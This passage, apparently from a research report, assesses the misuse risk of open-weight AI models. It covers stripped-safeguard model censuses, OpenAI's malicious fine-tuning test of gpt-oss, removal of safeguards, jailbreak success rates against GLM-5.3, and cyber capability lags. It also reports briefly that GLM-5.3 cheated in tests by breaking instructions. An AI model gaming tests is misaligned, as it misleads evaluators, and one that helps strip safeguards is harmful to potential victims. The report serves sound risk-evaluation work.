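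This supports judging the risk from determined actors by the most capable variant. A typical entry in any of these censuses is built for a home computer, so an assessor who examined one would underestimate what a well-equipped group could run.

The totals don't measure danger, because they count weak and strong models equally. One of the ten most downloaded models that Lin and colleagues flagged has 125 million parameters and is too weak to give useful help with any difficult crime, but it adds as much to the total as a model hundreds of times its size. Only direct tests of the strongest models without safeguards can show how dangerous they are.

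### What people install

Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of the models in Sokhansanj's census, close to the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The site doesn't publish downloads per user, and one person may download the same files many times, so neither figure shows how many people downloaded the models. But the comparison suggests that models stripped of safeguards account for a small part of all use of open-weight models.

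Downloads are even more concentrated than redistribution. Five accounts received 60.6% of them and twenty received 85.8%. (Sokhansanj's abstract gives the first figure as the share of the top 5% of accounts, and 10a Labs repeats the error. Five per cent of 1,303 accounts would be 65, and the top twenty alone had far more than 60%.)

It is less clear whether people prefer compressed copies. Sokhansanj counts compressed copies as 47.5% of entries but only 10.1% of downloads, and concludes that users favour full-precision models. The 10.1% figure is probably too low, because a single account, which 10a Labs identifies as the largest repackager, received 21.5% of all downloads in the same data. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from Ollama's library.

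The software people build on stripped models shows more clearly which ones they choose. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a stripped model. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase accelerated in mid-2025, months before the surge in new stripped models, and 10a Labs links it to Ollama's maturing library.

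The timing alone is weak evidence, since AI coding assistants were also making it easier to write applications of every kind. The applications' own instructions are stronger evidence. Ollama appears in 43% of them and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. One family of safeguard-free models powers 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its availability in Ollama's library. However, convenience doesn't fully explain which models get used. Models from the most heavily copied producer power only 109 applications, but those applications have more than a third of the whole group's GitHub stars.

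Ordinary Ollama users also seem to choose whatever model is convenient. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses where an Ollama server was open to outsiders. The most common model on them had only 135 million parameters. Six of the ten most common were default versions, which Ollama installs when the user doesn't specify another, and none of the ten had a name that marked it as stripped of safeguards. Because the scan covers only servers left exposed, many for a single day, it overrepresents careless operators and quick experiments and would miss a careful criminal.

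There is a little evidence about people with worse intentions. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that involved models without safeguards. Twenty advertised applications, and some sellers claimed theirs ran on GPT-J-6B, an early model with six billion parameters. Sellers of criminal services were evidently willing to use a weak model, at least in the early years. Lin and colleagues also found 52 websites running models without safeguards. The most popular model, which has 13 billion parameters, powered 18 of them. Most of these sites offered erotic role-play, for which a stronger model may not be worth the extra cost.

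The variant to examine for opportunistic actors is therefore the one that a popular program installs with one command. Even without improving any model, redistributors can raise the maximum capability available to people with modest skills by making an existing model easy enough for them to use.

### What "explicitly malicious" can show

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The label covers software designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and software for producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% were "ambiguous", meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. 10a Labs classed none of the applications as harmless, although 16% process documents and 37% are general chatbots.

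Lin and colleagues reached a very different figure. Two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications that used models without safeguards and judged only 14, or 6%, to be built for malicious services. They considered most of the others benign. All 14 offered sexual or otherwise explicit role-play or storytelling, including one that uses a 410-million-parameter model to imitate Hitler. 10a Labs covered a later period and counted 257 cybersecurity tools, so the mix of applications may have changed. But the definitions also differ, and a fourfold gap suggests that the percentage depends heavily on who classifies the applications.

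Both figures count applications by their apparent purpose. They are useful evidence that some developers openly want a model that will help with crime and can find one, but they don't show that the software works, that anyone has used it against a victim, or that a model with safeguards would have refused the same task. Security testers use hacking tools with permission, and some projects with menacing names may be jokes. The 1,643 applications had an average of about seven stars, which suggests that few have a large following.

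The label can also miss harmful uses. A fraudster can use an ordinary chatbot or document processor, and someone planning a serious attack has no reason to publish their code. Because developers have no record of private use, the remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. NPR reported, for example, that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. If the claim is true, a person with violent aims chose such a model, but it is still unknown whether its answers were correct or better than those from a search engine.

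## How is the worst variant's capability tested?

Developers usually test an open-weight model in the form they plan to release. They send it harmful requests and report how often it refuses. The refusal rate measures safeguard strength (s in the earlier formula). It gives little information about ability (c), the figure that matters for determined actors, because a model can refuse a request whether or not it could have answered it.

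Worst-case testing measures c by removing the safeguards and then drawing out as much harmful ability as possible. Removing the safeguards exposes what the model can already do, but extra training on the harmful subject, or tools such as a web browser, may make it better at the task. A test that only removes the refusals can therefore underestimate the worst variant's capability.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

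OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers acted as an attacker and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could, which they call "malicious fine-tuning". They assumed the attacker has technical skill, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own best training methods to estimate what the most sophisticated group could do.

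OpenAI's team gave gpt-oss extra training in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also covers AI systems that speed up AI research, but the team judged gpt-oss too far from dangerous capability in that area for extra training to matter. The framework calls a model's capability "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

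The researchers compared the resulting model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already classed as below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. They also had scores from scientists with PhDs for the biology tests. They had no human scores for cybersecurity, but expected that a professional could solve most of the tasks.

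### The biology results

Two of the four main biology tests measure knowledge. One uses multiple-choice questions on things that specialists know but seldom write down, and the other requires long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The remaining two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, require the model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The procedures in TroubleshootingBench were written by scientists from their own work and are not available online.

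The model scores below come from PaperNotes' unofficial summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which lists values the paper shows only as bars. The expert scores come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). All figures are percentages.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss, worst case | Best rival open model | o3 without refusals | Experts |
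|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long answers on weapons | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen 3) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The long-answer test shows that testing the released model can be badly misleading. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, so the score didn't measure its knowledge. Removing only its refusals raised the score to 62.5%, and further training and web browsing raised it to 71.5%. On the other tests, the released model rarely refused because the questions are harmless in themselves, and its score changed much less.

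The expert scores were calculated in different ways. The 80% is the score for a group of experts' most common answers. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% on the same test, and every model beat that. The 36.4% is also an 80th-percentile score, but from only 12 scientists. On ProtocolQA, even the median expert, at 42%, beat every model. The worst-case gpt-oss was therefore good at answering written questions about biology but still poor at working out why an experiment had failed.

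Wallace and colleagues report that the worst-case model scored one point higher than o3 on unwritten knowledge and lower on everything else. In the PaperNotes figures, o3 is slightly ahead on that test too, but a one-point gap either way means little. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more sets of questions. On average, the worst-case model matched o3 on these and beat DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing by three to five points. SecureBio also tested the model by hand and gave it longer tasks. According to OpenAI, it found that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 overall and had less depth.

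Among open models, the worst-case gpt-oss was generally the strongest, with a clear lead on TroubleshootingBench. On most tests, though, another open model already scored close to it. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

That comparison was uneven because Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for harm and gave it a browser, but tested the rival models without either. They point out that this underestimates the rivals, which strengthens their conclusion about gpt-oss, because its lead over matched rivals would have been smaller. But it also means nobody knew how capable the worst variant in the whole population was. Browsing raised gpt-oss's score on unwritten knowledge by about eight points. The same gain would have put Kimi K2 at about 83%, above the expert consensus. The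 real gain might have been smaller, but only a worst-case test of Kimi K2 could have measured it.

### The cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 of the easier ones and tested it on challenges for professionals. The training raised its score by less than the margin of error and left it three percentage points below o3.

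They also used five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, in which the model had to chain several steps into a complete attack. No model completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, but the model card, also from OpenAI, reports none.

Malicious training improved capability less in cybersecurity than in biology. The released model never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals changed nothing. Browsing also helped little. The trained model didn't try it in 74% of attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. An attacker can't easily fix these by training on hacking puzzles, but the developer of the next base model may well fix them for everyone. This supports the earlier point that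 the worst variant's capability depends largely on the strength of the base model.

Repeated attempts could partly make up for the model's weak skills. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from far fewer attempts.

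OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain. The ICLR 2026 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* states its overall conclusion as a belief that the new harm from the release is limited. These findings apply to a model from August 2025 and can't be used to judge the cyber abilities of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which came out a year later.

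### What METR made of the method

OpenAI asked three outside parties to check its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent.

METR alone made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other. OpenAI replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' scores, and added training material on faulty laboratory procedures. It also described the attacker it had in mind more precisely, and published scores for a model version with refusals removed but no other added training, so that readers could tell refusal from inability. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

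METR's remaining doubt was about the threshold. OpenAI has not published what score would make a model High, or which experts it would have to beat. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share or explain them.

This matters because the argument for safety depends on two claims, that gpt-oss is no more capable than o3 and that o3 is below High. An outsider can check the first against published scores but has to take the second on trust. By METR's account, o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in written procedures. Someone who thinks this skill is a poor guide to danger could accept every number in the study and still reject its conclusion.

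METR's approval is also limited in scope. METR considered only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days, and the early results it saw were for o4-mini, a closed model. It did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its text, and at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between drafts of the study. METR says its conclusions did not change.

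### Ability with and without safeguards

OpenAI studied one model in depth. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) made simpler measurements on ten models to see how the effect of removing safeguards depends on model size. They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The team, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, has published its software so that developers can run the same tests.

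For each model, they measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about subjects relevant to weapons and the share of openly dangerous requests it complied with. They multiplied the two to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities", using the earlier formula e = c(1 − s) with accuracy as c and the compliance rate as 1 − s. The safety gap is the difference in e between the released model and the same model without safeguards.

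In the biology tests on Llama models, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%. For a model with 85% accuracy, going from 5% to 95% compliance would raise e from 0.04 to 0.81.

Among the released models, e stayed below 0.05 at almost every size. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which complied more often than its relatives. Among the stripped models, e rose with size, so the gap between the released and stripped models grew. Anyone who tested only the released models would have seen no sign that the larger ones were more dangerous.

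Knowledge probably grows more steeply with model size than the raw scores do. Each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would get 25% right. After a standard correction for guessing, accuracy doubles from about 40% in the smallest Llama model to 80% in the largest, while the raw scores rise by about half.

The product is still a crude estimate of harmful help. The questions that measure accuracy are harmless, and the dangerous requests have no answer key, so nobody checked whether the stripped models answered them correctly. Dombrowski and colleagues note that their figure is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. But they did not train the models to be better at harmful tasks or give them tools, as OpenAI did, and in that respect their figure is too low.

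### What removing safeguards costs in ability

Dombrowski and colleagues found that how much ability a model loses depends on how its safeguards are removed. They asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model rate the answers. The ratings typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points when they removed the safeguards by fine-tuning, but hardly fell when they edited the weights directly, with no further training. They couldn't try direct editing on the 405-billion-parameter model because it was too large for their equipment.

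The loss from fine-tuning was smaller in larger models. It didn't appear in the multiple-choice scores, so a tester who relied on those alone would have missed it. Trivia is a limited guide to performance on harder tasks, because a model might keep its general knowledge but get worse at planning a long task.

OpenAI's results suggest that a skilled team can avoid most of the damage to a model's capability, even when it removes refusals through further training. Wallace and colleagues cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to close to 0% while keeping its score on a general science test. In the PaperNotes figures, removing refusals changed the unwritten-knowledge score from 68.0% to 67.0% and the TroubleshootingBench score from 23.0% to 23.7%. ProtocolQA fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, but it has only 108 questions, so the drop is about four questions.

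Many of the thousands of stripped models on public websites may therefore be noticeably less capable than the models they were made from, particularly small ones that hobbyists fine-tuned without much care. That would lower the average capability but not the maximum, because the best variant is probably a large model that somebody stripped competently.

### Why the estimate can be too high or too low

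Few people could repeat what OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, and most people also lack the money and the training software. The worst-case score is probably well above what someone working alone could achieve.

But people can also download models that a more capable group has published. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model for legitimate research and then releases the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker excluded such a case if the start-up had more resources than the assumed attacker, and METR was not asked to consider it. So although the estimate overstates what most people can make, it does not necessarily overstate what they may eventually be able to use.

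The estimate may also be too low, even for a skilled attacker. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons. Their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and other researchers have got better results by splitting a task among several cooperating AI agents. The team also did not try adding back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

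The researchers checked some of these possibilities. Letting the model answer many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its biology scores, and none of the additional methods they tried for cybersecurity added more than four percentage points. To see whether restoring the filtered material would help, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had seen about twice as much biology in training. The two did about equally well on biology tests. This suggests that an attacker would gain little from a quick attempt to restore the data, but also that the filtering had protected little.

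Such checks make the estimate more convincing for the methods of 2025, but they can't rule out better ones. After a release, the weights stay the same while tools and training techniques improve. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on a few examples and letting it reason for longer can raise its performance well above what standard tests show, and they say this hidden ability is poorly understood in open-weight models. A worst-case score therefore needs a date, and a developer who wants a current estimate has to repeat the test. A higher score on the later test would help defenders but come too late to affect the release.

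Testing one model at a time also misses what attackers could do with several. A reviewer proposed that OpenAI measure how much an open model could help with requests that a closed one refuses. OpenAI declined, saying that closed models seldom refuse the harmless questions in most of its tests, so the results would show little about real malicious tasks. That is a fair objection to using those questions, but it leaves the combined risk unmeasured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers could study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An open model could then contribute to harm that its own worst-case score doesn't reflect.

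It is also unclear how well the scores predict harm. All the biology tests are written, and gpt-oss works only with text, so the tests don't show whether a person could carry out the laboratory work with the model's help. If that work is the hard part, a high score on written questions is less alarming. A low score on finding errors is reassuring if that skill is a bottleneck for attackers.

### How many developers do this

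Worst-case testing is rare. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, as far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the disclosures of three other large developers. Meta mentioned tests for weapons risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba reported how rarely Qwen 2.5 complied with requests about crime and similar subjects, apparently with the model's safeguards in place. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1.

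In a review for the research organisation RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four criteria for evaluations suited to the particular risks of open weights. They examined 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none. Casper is an author of both this review and the March paper, so the two are not fully independent. Both rely on what developers publish, and some developers may run tests they don't report.

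Some developers now at least accept the reasoning, as Z.ai did in its framework with Concordia AI. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published after the release of its Inkling models, commits the company to robust safety testing and to the most open option the evidence supports. But a promise of robust testing is hard to compare with what OpenAI did unless developers also state whether they removed the safeguards and how hard they tried to draw out dangerous abilities.

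This kind of testing is difficult partly because few shared tools exist for it. FAR.AI's software can't remove safeguards from the very largest models on a single machine with eight high-end processors, and OpenAI relied on methods and data that other companies don't have. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations but that attackers can easily remove.

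## How far do the best open models trail the best closed ones?

OpenAI released the closed model o3 less than four months before gpt-oss, which roughly matched it on biology questions. The time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it is called a capability lag. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two to seven months. The estimates differ partly because testers measured different abilities and partly because they counted from different dates.

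### How a lag is computed

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag at release as the number of days between the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and the publication of the open model's weights. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights on 4 November 2026. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

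By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro. The current lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a reader needs to know whether an estimate gives the current lag or the lag at a model's release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, so there is no steady trend.

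The lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that customers could immediately use the model through the company's own service, eleven days before the weights were released. Counting from then would give a lag of 53 days. For the worst variant, the weights' release is the right starting date, since people need the weights to remove the safeguards.

Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The figures therefore show how far open models trail publicly available closed models, and the gap with the best internal models may be larger.

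### The estimates for 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. An average is useful because the lag measured for a single model is unstable. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have tied with GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. The margin of error on its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so chance alone could move its lag by months.

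The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test to measure the gap in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. The second was a smaller set of simulated networks that a model had to attack unaided. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests.

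AISI put the lag at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month figure probably overstates the lag slightly, because the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

CAISI, the American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2's lag depended on the subject. Across all CAISI's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tests, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

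By October, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared it with closed models on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. The 6-7 month lag is longer than AISI's figure for short tasks, but the tests and the model were different, so this doesn't establish that the lag had widened since July.

| Estimate | Published | What was compared | Lag |
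|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on all tests | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber tests | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

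The model with the shortest general lag isn't necessarily the most dangerous. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber abilities. Its general lag of 64 days is therefore a poor measure of how far open models trail in hacking.

All these estimates also describe the open models as released, without the training for harmful use that OpenAI gave gpt-oss before testing it. If such training raises a model's score, its most capable safeguard-free variant trails the closed models by less than the table suggests.

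### Why private tests and long tasks tend to show larger gaps

Some questions from public tests end up in training data, and developers also train models on tasks that resemble well-known tests. Both practices improve test scores more than general ability. If developers of open models do this more than developers of closed ones, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is. Large closed developers may also learn more from paying customers, whose work is more varied than any test.

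An unfamiliar test hints at this. According to Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, compared with four months on the general index. But that test also depends on vision, and open models may be weaker at vision.

Private tests can instead make the lag look longer than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and run an open model through another host. If that host has set the model up badly, the model scores lower. AISI used other hosts for the open models it tested, though it reports no sign of this problem.

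Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one with the same probability. At 98% per step, the model completes the whole attack 52% of the time, compared with only 19% at 95% per step. Short tests can miss a difference of three percentage points, so two models that look equal on them may perform very differently on a long attack.

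Real failures don't follow this pattern exactly, because a model may get stuck at the same step every time. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of a 32-step network and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

The security company Irregular saw a similar pattern. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 was close to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 in overall ability but less reliable. It often completed the first stages of a multi-step attack but finished none of the attacks in one set of long challenges. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that its successor, GLM-5.3, did better, with some successes on multistage attacks in Irregular's October tests. GLM-5.3 also cheated in separate tests by breaking instructions,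 so a high score needs checking before anyone treats it as skill.

How far GLM-5.3 trails Anthropic's Mythos 5 depends heavily on the task, according to Z.ai's own figures. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at detecting flaws, just ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

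### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 under test

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The score reflects how far a model progresses, from reaching the flawed code to taking control of the target.

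*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running an attacker's own code on the target. The best closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5.

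Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, and the other nine ended around step 15 on average. The two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven attempts out of ten. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so Kimi K3's average number of steps understates what it makes possible. But the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route through it. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

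They called the assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, so it has a larger margin of error than other models' scores, which are based on more tests.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The American models ran without their outer safeguards, so the scores of 32.2% and 76.2% measure the models' ability, not how much help a member of the public would get from them.

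SaferAI, a safety non-profit, judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes the findings, citing an earlier report by TechCrunch.

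On those tasks, GLM-5.2 may have the higher effective misuse capability even though it is less able. The incomplete test also makes the comparison with Opus 4.7 on cyber tasks less certain. The only 2026 estimate for biology among these is "a few months", which is weak evidence for the subject where the worst variant may matter most.

### Lag and level

A lag is a length of time, while a level is what a model can do. The two are easy to confuse, because "six months behind" sounds like a statement about how weak open models are. If F(t) is the ability of the best closed model at time t and the lag is a constant L, the best open model's ability is

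O(t) = F(t − L)

Suppose the best closed model gains two points a month and the best open model trails it by six months. The open model is always 12 points behind, but it also gains 24 points a year. A constant lag delays each level of ability by the same amount but doesn't prevent open models from reaching it.

When the lag shrinks, open models are improving faster than closed ones. The midpoints of AISI's two ranges are 8 months and 5.5 months. If the lag fell from 8 to 5.5 months over a year, open models would have covered 14.5 months of closed-model progress in 12 months.

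The best open-weight score on ExploitBench was 24% in June 2026 (GLM-5.2), 32% in July (Kimi K3) and 54% in August (GLM-5.3). Z.ai reported the August score itself, and its test conditions may have differed from the institutes'. Even so, the cyber capability of open-weight models seems to have risen sharply over the summer, while estimates of their lag behind closed models in this area stayed at several months.

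An open model's lag can also change while its capability stays the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell another 29 days behind between 4 November and 3 December, but it was no less useful to a criminal afterwards.

The danger thresholds discussed earlier are fixed levels of capability. If a closed model crosses one today and open models lag by a constant six months, an open model will cross it in six months, and defenders have until then to prepare. The open model will still trail the best closed one, but it will be capable enough for someone who needs only the threshold level.

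### Did an open model match the gains of April 2026?

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. Digital Today reported that on the hardest of AISI's short tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%. If open models trail by four to seven months, one would reach that level between August and November. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat those gains.

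Kimi K3, released in July, mostly fell short of the best closed models. It completed one attack in ten on The Last Ones, which is hard to distinguish from the two in ten that Digital Today reported for GPT-5.5. But it failed to run code on any ExploitBench target, which suggests a real gap.

GLM-5.3 is a stronger candidate. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues concluded in September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", since GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that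 comparison, but others have also found GLM-5.3 highly capable.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model used them to work out the flaws and build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 of computing each. Opening a web page was enough to let an attacker read a victim's files and steal their passwords. This was easier than finding and exploiting an unknown flaw, because the published fixes helped the model find the flaws.

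It is less clear that GLM-5.3 fully equals the April models. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months. Counting back from the release of the weights at the end of August gives January or February, before the April gains. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, instead count back from October, which gives March or April. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% on ExploitBench doesn't settle the question, because the 78.0% reported beside it is the score of Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview.

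An open model therefore reached the same kind of ability four to five months after April, near the early end of the predicted window, but it may be weaker or less reliable than the models it followed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also due within the window, but it is unlikely to match those earlier models because Moonshot decided to reduce its hacking ability. One successful prediction only modestly supports the estimated lag, especially since the window was three months wide.

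Whether to count Mythos Preview depends on the question being asked. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, so a method like Raschka's, which considers only publicly available models, would exclude it and start from GPT-5.5. An open model that matched Mythos Preview would give the public capabilities that no closed model from April had given it without safeguards.

### Who can run the largest models

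The best open-weight models are also among the hardest to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), and K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of it. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 1.4 terabytes, about ninety times the 15.8-gigabyte file size most common among stripped models on Hugging Face. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which saves computation by using only some of its parameters for each piece of text, but the machine still has to store all of them, and no home graphics card has close to enough memory.

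People with ordinary computers face a longer lag. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier. If the same holds for hacking, home computers would be able to run models with the hacking ability of the best April 2026 models by about April 2027. This is a rough guess, because Epoch AI measured general ability and did so before the latest very large models came out.

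Hosted services weaken the limit considerably, because the hosting company runs the model on its own machines and charges customers for the text they process. AISI put the price of one long attempt on a simulated network at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Zhang's imagined researcher, with less than $1,000, could pay for about twenty attempts with GLM-5.2 without owning special equipment.

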